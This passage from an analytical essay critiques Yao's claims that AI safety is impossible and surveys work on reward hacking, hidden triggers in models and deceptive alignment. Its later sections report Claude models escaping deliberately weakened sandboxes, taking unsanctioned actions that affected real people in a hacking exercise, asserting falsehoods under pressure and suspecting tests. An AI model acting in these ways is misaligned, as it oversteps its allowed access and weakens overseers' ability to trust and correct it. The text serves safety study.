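The required amount of data may depend on the distribution. To fix the amount in advance, developers must also know, for each length, a lower bound on the probability that a question is no longer than that. Without these bounds, any training method given any fixed amount of data has an expected error rate of at least one half for some truth and some distribution.

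| Result | Models | Truth | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, negative | All models on a list that a program can produce | One computable truth built from the list | Every version is wrong on infinitely many inputs |
| Xu and colleagues, positive | One suitable model | Any truth on a list that a program can produce | No errors after finitely many examples |
| Suzuki and colleagues, negative | All computable models | One truth that no program can compute | Every model is wrong on infinitely many inputs |
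| Suzuki and colleagues, positive | One suitable training method | Any truth | A low probability of error under the three conditions |

The training method in the positive proof memorises the training answers, repeats them when the same questions come up, and returns an empty string for anything else. If there are K equally likely questions, the probability that m random examples omit a given question is about e^(−m/K), so reaching an error rate of 1% takes about 4.6 × K examples. That is about 66 million examples for strings of exactly five characters from an alphabet of 27, and about 4.6 × 10^100 for prompts of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000.

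Suzuki and colleagues prove that if the truth can be anything at all, any method needs, in the worst case, an amount of data that grows exponentially with the length of the questions. They do not offer memorisation as a practical method, and they expect that assumptions about real language would reduce the amount of data needed. They argue that when a real model hallucinates, the cause is its data or its algorithm, and that the diagonal argument does not explain it.

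That much seems right, because the diagonal theorem gives no error rate and holds even for models that are almost never wrong. But the positive theorem does not show that developers can reach a low error rate with the data they have. Xu and colleagues mention a parallel result that is closer to practice, Kalai and Vempala's statistical lower bound on how often calibrated language models hallucinate.

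Whether a small probability of error is acceptable depends on the use. Suzuki and colleagues compare it to data compression, where engineers routinely accept a negligible risk of losing information. The comparison relies on users' questions coming from the same distribution as the training data. Someone who searches for questions that a model gets wrong draws from a different distribution, and the theorem does not bound how often they will succeed.

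## Whether training can reach safe policies

Besides the theorem on universal techniques, Yao claims that safe settings of a neural network are so rare that training will almost never find one, and that training for capability moves a network away from them. If that were true, the gap in the diagonal proof would hardly matter in practice, because developers could not reach a safe policy anyway.

### The measure-zero theorem

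Yao argues that the set of parameter settings that make a ReLU network robustly safe has measure zero. A policy is robustly safe if its outputs stay harmless when any input shifts by less than some distance ε. Each setting of a network's n parameters is a point in n-dimensional space, and a set of these points has measure zero if it has no volume in that space, just as a line has no area in a plane. A point picked at random has zero probability of landing in such a set, even if the set contains infinitely many points.

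The proof uses a safety margin M(w), the distance from the inputs to the nearest boundary between harmless and harmful outputs in the network with parameters w. Yao counts the network as robustly safe if M(w) is at least ε, and assumes that M varies continuously with w. If the safe settings had positive volume, a standard theorem implies that some safe setting w₀ would be a density point: the safe share of a ball around w₀ would approach 100% as the ball shrinks. Yao argues that every such ball also contains an unsafe setting, and takes this to be a contradiction.

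This works only when M(w₀) is exactly ε. If the margin is larger, continuity guarantees that a small enough change leaves the network safe. For example, suppose ε is 0.1, M(w₀) is 0.3, and moving the parameters by a distance r changes the margin by at most 2r. Every setting within 0.1 of w₀ then has a margin of at least 0.1, so the safe settings include a ball with positive volume. Yao says that a small step can still push the margin below ε, but here the step would have to be longer than 0.1.

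A point could be a density point of the safe settings even if every ball around it contained an unsafe one, because the definition requires only that the share of safe settings approach 100% as the balls shrink. Similarly, every interval on the number line contains rational numbers, yet a number picked at random from the interval is irrational with probability 1.

A very small network shows that the theorem itself is false. Let the input x lie between 0 and 1, and let the output be

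f(x) = v · max(0, ux + c) + b,

where an output above 2 is harmful. If u, v, c and b all lie between −0.5 and 0.5, the output never exceeds 1. It stays below 2 even if x shifts by a full unit in either direction. All these settings are robustly safe, and they fill a four-dimensional cube of volume 1.

Some requirements give a safe set of measure zero. If the only acceptable output on some input were exactly 0.3, the slightest change to b would violate the requirement. Yao's harm function can classify a range of outputs as harmless, so it does not require such precision.

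In a summary for general readers, Yao explains the result differently, saying that the safe set has no volume if even one safety rule depends on real-world context missing from the training data. The proof never uses such a rule. A network that lacks the context might also have a reply that is harmless in every context, such as a refusal.

Measure zero means little for networks on real computers, because they have only finitely many settings and any finite set of points has measure zero. The safe and unsafe settings both have measure zero, yet training always ends at a setting in one of the two sets. The useful quantity is the fraction of settings that are safe.

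### Yao's simulation

Yao estimated such a fraction by drawing 50,000 linear policies at random and calculating each one's hazard probability. Most were around 5% to 8%. Only 186 policies (0.372%) fell below the chosen threshold of 1%.

The simulation suggests that about one random linear policy in 270 is acceptable. At that rate, drawing 1,000 of them would give a 98% chance of finding at least one acceptable policy without any training. Yao presents the result as support for the measure-zero theorem, but if acceptable policies had measure zero, the expected number of them in the sample would be zero.

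The threshold allows some harm, so the simulation does not show how many policies are perfectly safe. But another of Yao's theorems extends measure-zero results from perfect safety to every error tolerance above zero, which conflicts with these numbers. Its proof wrongly treats the policies that meet a loose tolerance as a subset of those that meet a strict one. The strict set is the subset, because every policy with an error of at most 0.1% also has an error of at most 1%. The theorem would also apply to a tolerance of 100%, which every policy meets, so it would imply that the whole parameter space has no volume.

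### Counting functions

Yao also argues by counting functions instead of settings. If a network can compute N different functions and only one is safe, the safe fraction is 1/N. Yao gives this fraction as 2^(−2^m) for a network with expressiveness m, which is about 1 in 10^308 when m is 10.

Yao defines expressiveness m as the ability to produce any pattern of 0s and 1s on any set of m inputs. There are 2^m such patterns, so the fraction should be 2^(−m). The larger exponent applies when the inputs are m bits long, because there are 2^m such inputs and therefore 2^(2^m) patterns.

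| m | Safe fraction with m inputs | Safe fraction with m-bit inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 16 |
| 4 | 1 in 16 | 1 in 65,536 |
| 5 | 1 in 32 | 1 in 4.3 billion |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | About 1 in 10^308 |

Both columns are based on the assumption that only one function is safe. This is true in the toy setting, where 0 is the only harmless output, but a chatbot has many harmless replies to most prompts. Suppose there are 1,000 possible outputs and one is harmful. On 10-bit inputs, the fraction of functions that are safe is 0.999^1,024, or about 36%. With 20-bit inputs it falls to about 1 in 10^456, so safe functions become extremely rare once there are enough inputs, whichever way we count them.

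However, a network's settings are not spread evenly over the functions it can compute. For example, suppose a unit reads two bits, x₁ and x₂, and outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is above 0, and 0 otherwise. Always outputting 0 is one of the 16 possible functions of two bits, or about 6% of them. But if we draw w₁, w₂ and b uniformly between −1 and 1, the unit computes that function 27% of the time.

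To check this, let c = −b. The unit always outputs 0 when c is at least 0 and neither w₁, w₂ nor their sum exceeds c. For c between 0 and 1, the qualifying pairs (w₁, w₂) cover an area of (1 + c)² − c²/2 in a square of area 4. Averaged over these values of c, this is 13/24 of the square. No pairs qualify when c is negative, which happens half the time, so the probability that the unit always outputs 0 is 13/48, or about 27%. No setting of this unit makes it output 1 exactly when the two bits differ.

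### Rare functions that training finds

Training is a guided search, so it can find extremely rare functions. For example, there are 100 ordered pairs of digits and 19 possible sums, which gives about 10^128 functions from pairs to sums. Only one of them is addition, yet a small network can easily learn it from examples. If training could not find such rare functions, it could not produce capable networks.

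Yao argues that finding the safe set would require covering the whole parameter space, which takes around 2^1,000,000 samples for a network with a million parameters. Yao applies the same reasoning to gradient descent, the standard training method, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters in the direction that most reduces a measure of error. But gradient descent need not cover the space. Suppose the error is the sum of the squares of a million parameters, and each step halves every parameter. The error is zero only at the point where every parameter is zero. After 20 steps, the distance to that point is less than a millionth of its starting value, and the number of steps does not depend on the number of parameters.

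A better measure of the difficulty is the amount of information needed to pick out the safe policies. Yao's theorem about learning starts from a probability distribution over policies before training. If this distribution gives the safe policies zero probability, no finite amount of information can concentrate it on them. That step is correct, but if their probability is a positive number p, log₂(1/p) bits are enough. This is about eight bits for the 0.372% in the simulation, and 1,024 bits, which would fit in a short text message, for a fraction of 2^(−1,024).

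For prompts of realistic length, specifying an arbitrary function would take far more bits than any computer can store, but a simple function, such as "output 0 on every input", takes very few. A network can therefore learn safe behaviour only if that behaviour has a description short enough to fit in the network. Yao argues that it doesn't, because laws, taboos and other rules are too numerous and arbitrary to compress, but gives no estimate of how much space they need or how much a network has. A model with 7 billion parameters at 16 bits each takes up 14 gigabytes, while a million rules of 1,000 characters each would take up about 1 gigabyte. But the model also has to store everything else it knows, and the rules may interact in ways that a list does not capture.

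Gradient descent also needs training data that shows which direction is safer. Yao points out that learning about a disaster from experience requires at least enough samples for one to occur. For a one-in-a-million disaster, about three million independent samples give a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. Developers can add examples they have written or simulated, but only of disasters they have thought of. This lack of data is a more serious obstacle than the rarity of safe functions, and it would remain even if safe settings were common.

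### Training paths and thin sets

Yao also has a "topological" theorem, which states that a training path almost never meets the set of perfectly safe policies. It rests on three axioms:

- The safe set is thin, with a dimension below n − 1 in a space of n dimensions.
- Training starts from a random point whose distribution gives no weight to sets without volume.
- A typical training path that starts outside a thin set never enters it.

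The conclusion follows almost immediately from these axioms, so the theorem adds nothing to the evidence that safe policies are out of reach. In the main text, Yao says the earlier theorems establish the thinness, but the measure-zero theorem would not be enough to do so even if it were true. The equator, for example, has no area, but every route from Norway to Chile crosses it. A path on a surface can be expected to miss a single point, but it must cross a line that separates its start from its end.

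Yao justifies the first axiom by saying that many safety constraints must hold at once. That would make the safe set thin if the constraints were exact equations, because each independent equation typically removes one dimension. But constraints such as "the output is at most 2" are inequalities, which usually leave a region with volume if they leave anything. The tiny network above satisfies its constraint throughout a four-dimensional cube, and a path can enter such a region and stay there.

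The third axiom treats training as a typical smooth path, but training data can steer the path towards the safe set. In the example with a million squares, the path approaches a single point from every starting position. It satisfies the axiom because it never reaches the point, but never reaching it makes no practical difference if all settings close to the point are safe.

The follow-up paper makes a similar claim about functions. Yao cites a theorem by the mathematician Hassler Whitney to argue that almost all smooth functions are densely packed with points of instability, and that almost all sufficiently complex networks therefore are too. Whitney's theorem does not support this, because it shows that the singular points of a typical smooth map from one plane to another lie along curves, with cusps only at isolated points, and that most of the plane has no singular points.

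### Proxy rewards and the choice of policy set

Research on reward hacking shows how much a theorem can depend on its policy space. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trying to maximise a numerical reward. Designers can rarely write down exactly what they want, so they use a proxy, a reward that stands in for the true one. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy hackable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the true reward.

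One example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is 1 for each clean room, but the proxy leaves out the kitchen. If a policy is a choice of which rooms to clean, there are eight policies, and the proxy is unhackable because it never reverses the true reward's ranking of two policies, though it sometimes ranks two policies equally when the true reward does not.

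The proxy becomes hackable if the robot's policy can include coin tosses, even though neither reward changes. One policy cleans only the kitchen, for a true reward of 1 and a proxy reward of 0. Another tosses a coin and cleans the attic on heads and nothing on tails, for an average of 0.5 on both rewards. The first policy has the higher true reward, but the second has the higher proxy reward.

Skalse and colleagues prove that in an environment with finitely many states and actions, when all policies are allowed, including those that choose actions at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. The proof uses the fact that a policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. If two rewards weight these frequencies differently, some small change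 to the policy usually raises one reward and lowers the other. Considering only policies that score well on the proxy doesn't prevent this, because small changes in every direction are still possible.

For finite sets of policies, by contrast, Skalse and colleagues prove that a useful unhackable proxy always exists. They start from the true reward and gradually change it until any further change would reverse the order of two policies. At that point the two policies tie, so the new reward differs from the true one but doesn't reverse its ranking of any pair.

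*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) later showed that this second theorem needs a further condition, that the policies' action frequencies do not all lie on one line. With only two policies, for example, any reward that gives them different values ranks them either as the true reward does or in the opposite order, so no proxy can be both different from the true reward and unhackable.

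The same paper extends this analysis to world models, which a system uses to predict the results of its actions. A world model is exploitable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the real environment. Exploitability is essentially unavoidable on large policy sets, as hackability is for rewards. On finite sets, however, the conditions that guarantee an unhackable proxy do not guarantee an unexploitable world model. The paper also derives a planning horizon within which any reversal stays below a chosen size.

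*Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues that the original definition of reward hacking is too strict to be useful, since it counts nearly every imperfect proxy as hackable. It proposes a definition based on proxies correlated with the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues had already called their definition "arguably too strict". A robot that learns to wash dishes is unlikely to stumble on a policy that solves climate change, so a proxy that undervalues that policy does little harm. Their theorem shows that the policy space contains a pair of policies that the proxy ranks in the wrong order, but training may not find them. They write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking", and cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which optimising a flawed proxy led to hacking in five of nine settings.

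### Capability and safety in successive models

Yao claims that in highly capable networks, the changes that most improve capability generally make safety worse. This claim is easier to compare with evidence. Yao only sketches a proof, in which training for capability favors broad patterns and smooths away the sharp exceptions that safety depends on. The follow-up makes the stronger claim that every increase in capability creates a denser field of possible failures.

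Even if the two goals conflict in this way, training can improve both unless they are exactly opposed. Suppose a network has two parameters, capability rises fastest in the direction (1, 0), and safety rises fastest in the direction (−0.6, 0.8). A step in the direction (1, 0) makes safety worse, but a step in the direction (0.4, 0.8) improves both at the same rate. Multiplying out the coordinates gives 0.4 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.4 for capability and 0.4 × (−0.6) + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.4 for safety.

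Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how Anthropic tested whether its models would take advantage of a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to isolate an AI agent from other systems. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, released in June, and 3.3% for Opus 5.5, another recent model.

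Mythos 5.2 is also more capable. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, notes that it is better at finding software vulnerabilities, a skill that could help a model escape a sandbox. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, relied partly on information from Anthropic and judged it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards against misuse. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Mythos 5.2 wrote a machine-checkable version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours.

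Capability rose while this kind of misbehaviour fell by a factor of about 13, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that more capable models must be less safe. The comparison does not test Yao's narrower claim about the direction of individual training steps, because nobody measured those directions. It also cannot show which change lowered the rate, because the two finished models may differ in many ways.

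An incident in July 2026 gave Anthropic a particular reason to work on this behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access on and the model's usual cyber safeguards off. The model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this and similar incidents partly to two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

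Other measures moved in different directions. When Anthropic monitored Mythos 5.1, the version between the two, it found one class of misbehaviour in fewer than 0.01% of completions. But under pressure the model was less honest than other recent Claude models, and more often followed instructions to assert things it knew to be false. Different kinds of safety can improve or worsen separately as capability grows, so a theorem about the conflict between safety and capability would have to specify which kind it covers.

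Yao also cites published findings in support of the conflict. In one, more capable models made more errors. In another, a study of few-shot reasoning, results got worse and then better as models grew, which shows only that growth can hurt performance for a while.

### Reading a low failure rate

Under the strict definition, a policy that misbehaves in 3.1% of scenarios is unsafe, and so is one that misbehaves once in a billion. The sandbox tests therefore do not show that training has ever reached a safe policy, only that developers can produce policies that misbehave much less often in a given test. The claims about measure and counting do not rule out such improvement.

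The 3.1% rate of misbehaviour also depends on the test. Anthropic weakened the sandbox on purpose, so the figure is not an estimate for ordinary use, and the rate could be higher in situations the test did not include. Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, which makes its behaviour outside tests harder to predict.

The risk of a violation also grows with repeated use. If each scenario carried an independent 3.1% risk, the chance of at least one violation in 100 scenarios would be about 96%.

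Rates for rare events depend heavily on what counts as an opportunity. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error gave them access. Anthropic found three of the cases in about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests in which the model might have had internet access, or one in 47,000. It then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found four cases in all, or one in 120 million. Most of those transcripts gave the model little chance to break into anything, so the second figure is weak evidence of what a model would do if it had the chance.

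Yao argues that powerful systems need an error rate of at most one in a billion, and calculates that a system making 1,000 decisions per second would still fail every 11.6 days at that rate. Testing alone can hardly establish such a low rate, since 95% confidence would require about three billion independent tests without a failure. The guarantee for an output check with a reliable judge comes from a proof, so the check would not need these tests.

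A lower failure rate can also lead people to rely on a model more. The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, Anthropic's account of an earlier model, reports that the model was so much more reliable than its predecessors that staff used it more widely, often with more access and less supervision. On the rare occasions when it failed, it sometimes took reckless measures to finish a difficult task. If a model fails a tenth as often per task but people give it a hundred times as many tasks, the number of failures rises tenfold.

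## Policies chosen to defeat a technique

The failure rates above come from models that nobody designed to fail. The builder of a diagonal policy, by contrast, starts from the techniques and chooses a policy to defeat them. How much this helps the builder depends on whether the policy or the technique is chosen last.

### The order of choice

Suppose policy 1 outputs a harmful 1 on input 1 and 0 on every other input. Policies 2 and 3 do the same for inputs 2 and 3, respectively. Techniques A, B and C each set the output to 0 on two of these inputs and change nothing else.

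| | A clears inputs 2 and 3 | B clears inputs 1 and 3 | C clears inputs 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | Unsafe | Safe | Safe |
| Policy 2 | Safe | Unsafe | Safe |
| Policy 3 | Safe | Safe | Unsafe |

If an attacker knows that a developer has committed to technique A, the attacker can defeat it by supplying policy 1. Techniques B and C each have a policy that defeats them too. If the attacker has to supply the policy first, the developer can pick either of the two techniques that work. If the developer instead picks a technique at random after the attacker has committed, without looking at the policy, the attacker succeeds a third of the time, whichever policy they chose.

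In Yao's theorem on universal techniques, the attacker chooses a policy after the whole list of techniques is fixed. But the attacker's task is also harder, because a single policy must be unsafe in every column of the table, and none of the listed policies is. A fourth policy that outputs 1 on all three inputs would meet this requirement. However, a developer who can still combine techniques after seeing that policy could make it safe by applying any two of them in sequence.

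### Who could choose last

In ordinary training, nobody chooses a policy to defeat a later safety method, but selection can have a similar effect unintentionally. If developers discard every version that fails a fixed test and keep training until one passes, that version may have passed because of a gap in the test.

Someone who tampers with a model can exploit such a gap. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer et al., 2024) gives an example in which the US tax authority buys a model to screen tax returns for fraud. The supplier, Eve, delivers a model that correctly classifies 90% of randomly chosen returns but secretly approves every return from a list of favoured people. Eve can predict that the buyer will check average accuracy, so she builds the model to pass that check. She does not know what else the buyer may do to the model after delivery.

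The other candidate is the model itself. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) discusses deceptive alignment, the possibility that an advanced AI could learn to cooperate only when subtle cues suggest that it is in training. Such a model would be in a weaker position than Eve because it can influence its parameters only through its behavior in training. It would also have to guess what a technique will do, since simulating its own training would take far too much compute.

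### Yao's case for the worst case

Yao anticipates the objection that worst-case results may not matter in practice. The example is Quicksort, a method of sorting lists whose running time grows with the square of the list's length in the worst case, although it is usually fast. Yao gives four reasons why advanced AI is different:

- Capable systems with bad aims look for edge cases, so every deployment becomes a worst case.
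- Greater capability raises the stakes and also makes a system better at finding those edge cases.
- A single failure could be catastrophic, which makes good average behaviour little comfort.
- A system may appear aligned in tests and pursue other aims in use, or create situations unlike any in its training.

An opponent who can predict how quicksort will run can force its worst case. Quicksort picks one item, the pivot, and splits the rest into smaller and larger items. If the pivot is always the first item, sorting a list of 1,000 different items that is already in order takes 499,500 comparisons, and anyone who knows the rule can supply such a list. If the program draws each pivot at random, any list of that length fixed beforehand takes about 11,000 comparisons on average, because the opponent can't choose the list to match the pivots.

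The first two reasons concern searching for harmful opportunities, which differs from building a policy to defeat a technique. In the earlier example, a policy does harm on only one of the trillion or so 40-bit inputs, and random tests would almost certainly miss it. A searcher who can tell whether each changed bit brings them closer will find that input in about 40 tries, while one who can't tell needs about half a trillion on average. Yao is right that average failure rates can badly understate the danger from a capable searcher. But a search can only find failures that already exist, so it finds nothing if an output check with a reliable judge covers every output.

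Searching for ways to gain an advantage in the world also does not make a system's policy harder to verify. The coNP-completeness proof relies on policies specially built to encode hard logical formulas. To produce such a policy, the system would have to redesign itself, or a successor, with the verifier in mind.

The third reason, the harm a failure would cause, justifies demanding strong guarantees but doesn't show that they are unavailable. The fourth comes closest to describing a diagonal policy, because a system that behaves well in tests and badly elsewhere may have become that way in response to the tests. The theory of hidden triggers covers such policies.

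### Yao's theorem on hidden triggers

A hidden trigger, or backdoor, is an input on which a policy behaves differently from how it behaves on almost all other inputs, in a way that its builder has concealed. Yao's theorem on triggers covers techniques that preserve capability, meaning that the policy a technique produces has a circuit almost as large as the original's. For any such technique, according to the theorem, someone can build a policy whose harmful behaviour depends on a secret key. Checking whether the technique has made that policy safe is then supposed to take a circuit whose size grows exponentially with the number of input bits.

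The builder chooses the policy after the technique, so the theorem would not show that one policy defeats every technique. Another problem with the proof is that Yao's policy is harmful on about half of all inputs, so anyone can expose it by running it. The chance of seeing no harm on 20 random inputs is about one in a million. If the technique changes the policy but leaves the harmful behaviour in place, the same test exposes the changed policy.

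A rarer trigger would escape that test, but an output check would still be a counterexample. Suppose a policy outputs a harmful 1 when the trigger is present and a useful 2 otherwise, and the check changes every 1 to a 0 and keeps every 2. The checked policy outputs 0 exactly when the trigger is present, so it must still detect the trigger and needs a circuit about as large as before. Yet it is safe, and a certifier can see this from its text. Yao argues that a technique could remove the harm only by identifying the triggered inputs, which would break the cryptography, or by making the policy much simpler. The check does neither, because it acts only after the policy has produced an output.

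Yao's measure of difficulty also fails. It is the size of the smallest circuit that correctly determines whether one given policy is safe. The answer for one policy is a single yes or no, so a tiny circuit that always gives that answer is correct. A meaningful version would measure the size of the smallest single verifier that works for every possible key.

Cryptography provides a sounder limit. In 2022, Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can in some cases plant triggers that no efficient defender can detect, even by reading the whole model. This limit applies to judging a model in advance, and two later lines of work avoid it by giving the defender a different task.

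### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

Christiano and colleagues ask the defender only to judge one input at a time, while the model is running. They define the task as a game on a space F of policies that map n-bit strings to 0 or 1, where neither output has to represent harm.

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a probability distribution over inputs and an original policy f from F.
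2. A random draw from that distribution fixes the trigger x*.
3. The attacker chooses a changed policy f* from F. It must differ from f on x*, but the probability that it differs on a random input may be at most ε.
4. A fair coin decides whether the defender receives f with a new random input, or f* with the trigger. The defender must say which.

The defender can read the policy it receives and collect random examples of the policy's outputs. F is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some method wins against every attacker with probability at least 1 − δ.

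The attacker chooses after the defender's method is fixed, as the builder of a diagonal policy does. The defender can still win because the trigger x* is drawn at random after the attacker chooses f and before the attacker chooses f*. Suppose F contains the policies that output 1 on exactly one input, and all inputs are equally likely. If the attacker could choose f after seeing x*, it could pick an f that outputs 1 only on x* and an f* that outputs 1 only on some other random input. Whether shown f or f*, the defender would see a policy that outputs 1 on a random input, along with an unrelated random input, and could do no better than guess.

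For a defender with unlimited computing time, the answer depends on the VC dimension of F. This is the size d of the largest set of inputs on which the policies in F produce every possible pattern of 0s and 1s. Christiano and colleagues prove that, as d grows, the best possible confidence is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(dε)),

where Θ hides constant factors. So the defender does well when ε is much smaller than 1/d, and can do little better than guess when it is much larger.

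The winning method predicts what the original policy would output on the given input. It applies a learning algorithm to a random sample of the supplied policy's outputs, small enough that it probably contains no altered ones. It repeats this with new samples and raises the alarm if the majority prediction differs from the supplied policy's output. If d is 1,000 and ε is one in a million, each sample has about 200,000 outputs, and the chance of a wrong verdict is provably at most about 1.5%.

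Rare triggers are therefore easier to recognise when they arrive as inputs, although they are the hardest to find by testing. This holds in principle even for a large network. A policy space with VC dimension d has at least 2^d members, so a network with 7 billion 16-bit parameters and a yes-or-no output has a VC dimension of at most 1.12 × 10^11. If the trigger changes the network's output on at most one input in 10^14, the same calculation limits the chance of error to about 1.7%. But the method would need samples of 20 trillion outputs, and its learning step takes exponential time.

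### When a fast defence exists

With a limit of polynomial time on the defender, the results depend on the kind of policy.

| Policy space | Is there a fast defence? |
|---|---|
| Any class that an efficient algorithm can learn from random examples | Yes |
| Decision trees of polynomial size, with all inputs equally likely | Yes, in about the time of one run |
| All circuits of polynomial size | No, under cryptographic assumptions |

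The first result replaces the slow learning step with a fast one, so a class with a fast learning algorithm also has a fast defence. However, some classes have a fast defence but no fast learning algorithm, at least in a model of computation where programs can consult a shared random function.

The defence for decision trees needs no learning. A decision tree reads one input bit at a time until it reaches a leaf, which gives the output. The defender runs the supplied tree on the input and raises the alarm if the leaf is too deep.

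Suppose the trigger leads to a leaf at depth k in the original tree and to a leaf at depth k* in the changed tree. Together the two paths fix at most k + k* bits, so at least a fraction 2^−(k + k*) of all inputs follow both paths. The trees give different outputs on all of these inputs, because each leaf gives a single output and the outputs differ on the trigger. That fraction is therefore at most ε. If ε is 2^−40, then k + k* is at least 40.

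Now suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves. A random input reaches a given leaf at depth 20 or more with probability at most 2^−20, so the probability that it reaches any leaf that deep is below 0.1%. The trigger was random when the attacker chose the original tree, so k is almost certainly below 20, and k* must then be above 20. An alarm at depth 20 catches the changed tree at least 99.9% of the time and gives a false alarm on the original less than 0.1% of the time.

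The negative result for circuits assumes that a program can obfuscate a circuit, which means scrambling it without changing its behaviour, so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent circuits the program started from. Under this assumption, no fast defender does appreciably better than a coin toss, even if the attacker changes the output on only one input. Neural networks can imitate such circuits, so no fast defence works for every possible network. Christiano and colleagues think that ordinary training is unlikely to produce this construction, but that a trained network could well be obfuscated in a looser sense, since researchers still struggle to work out how networks compute their outputs.

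They are interested in triggers because of an analogy with deceptive alignment, in which f is a fully cooperative model, f* is a deceptive one and x* is an input on which it stops cooperating. They acknowledge that the analogy is flawed, because the attacker in the game has to work with a random trigger, whereas a deceptive model's trigger would come from its architecture and training data. A defence that learns from the model's outputs might fail because a similar learning process produced the deception.

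They have more hope for defences like the depth check, which examine how a model reaches its output. If a defender could spot the mechanism by which a model concludes that it is in training, the defence might carry over. Few examples exist. A simple version for logical formulas looks for gates that receive unusual patterns of inputs, but it fails because a formula can hide a trigger without any such gates. Developers have an advantage over the defender in the game because they can inspect the whole training process and its data.

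### Removing a trigger without finding it

Goldwasser and colleagues give up detection. They compare their approach to washing hands, which removes invisible germs and does no harm if there are none. Their game also gives the choices to different players.

| | Christiano and colleagues | Goldwasser and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the correct outputs? | The attacker | Nature |
| Who picks the input to judge? | Chance | The attacker |
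| What can the defender inspect? | The full policy | Only its outputs |
| Does the defender get correct examples? | No | In some of the methods |
| What must the defender do? | Tell whether the output was altered | Give an output that the attacker could not steer |

A mitigator is a procedure that takes a possibly tampered model and returns either a clean model or a clean output for one input. The definition of security starts from a distribution of clean models, which depends on the correct outputs but not on the supplied model. One example is whatever an honest training run would produce. For every supplied model whose average error is at most ε₀, a secure mitigator must meet two conditions:

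- What it returns is essentially the same as a draw from the clean distribution.
- Its average error is at most a chosen limit ε₁, except with negligible probability.

This definition fixes the clean distribution before the attacker picks a model, so no choice of model can move the result far from it. The replacing technique also has this property because it ignores the policy it receives, but a mitigator must also be accurate.

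The method is easiest to see on a straight line. Suppose the correct output for x is 2x + 1, and a tampered model is right everywhere except at x = 5, where it outputs 400. The mitigator queries the model at x = 1 and x = 3, gets 3 and 7, and extends the line to 11 at x = 5 without querying the model there.

With n input variables, the mitigator picks two random points that lie on a line with the input. Each point, taken alone, is equally likely to be anywhere in the input space, so an attacker who has corrupted only a small share of the space will rarely have corrupted either one. The mitigator repeats this procedure and takes the median of the results. An older defence, randomised smoothing, queries points close to the input, and an attacker can corrupt all of those together.

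The number of questions does not grow with n, whereas learning a linear function from scratch takes at least on the order of n examples. However, the method loses precision, because small errors at the two points can grow by a factor of 20n. With 100 variables, a model that is usually accurate to within 0.001 gives answers accurate only to within 2. Goldwasser and colleagues reduce this loss when the noise in the correct outputs is harmless. They also extend the method to polynomials and can produce an entire clean model for a class of functions that includes shallow decision trees.

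These guarantees do not require the buyer to trust the supplied model. The buyer can measure its average error on random examples, and the only security assumption is that the correct outputs have the right structure. Without that structure, answers on some inputs reveal nothing about the others, and Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a mitigator that can only query the model then has no real advantage over learning from scratch. They describe their results as preliminary evidence that such methods could help with real models. Nobody has shown that a chatbot's harmless replies have this kind of structure.

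A clean model may also be an unsafe policy. With an average error of 1%, it may still give harmful outputs on some inputs. The mitigator defeats Eve by ensuring that an attacker did not choose those inputs, but it does not prevent ordinary mistakes.

### Models that suspect a test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before release. According to its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), these tests indicate that several properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving system are weakening. Recent models also often suspect that they are being tested, and Mythos 5.2 did so more often than other recent Claude models.

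This suspicion makes good behaviour in tests harder to interpret. In replays of the exercise after the July 2026 incident, newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) notes that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement.

If a model always behaves well when it suspects a test, and it suspects one in 95% of tests, then only about 50 of 1,000 tests without a failure show how it behaves when it suspects nothing. With 95% confidence, 1,000 informative tests would put the failure rate below 0.3%, but 50 put it only below about 6%. This case is pessimistic because a model can consider that it is in a test without acting differently. The loss of evidence also depends on how much more often the model suspects a test during testing than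 in ordinary use. If it is equally suspicious in both, its behaviour in tests remains a fair guide.

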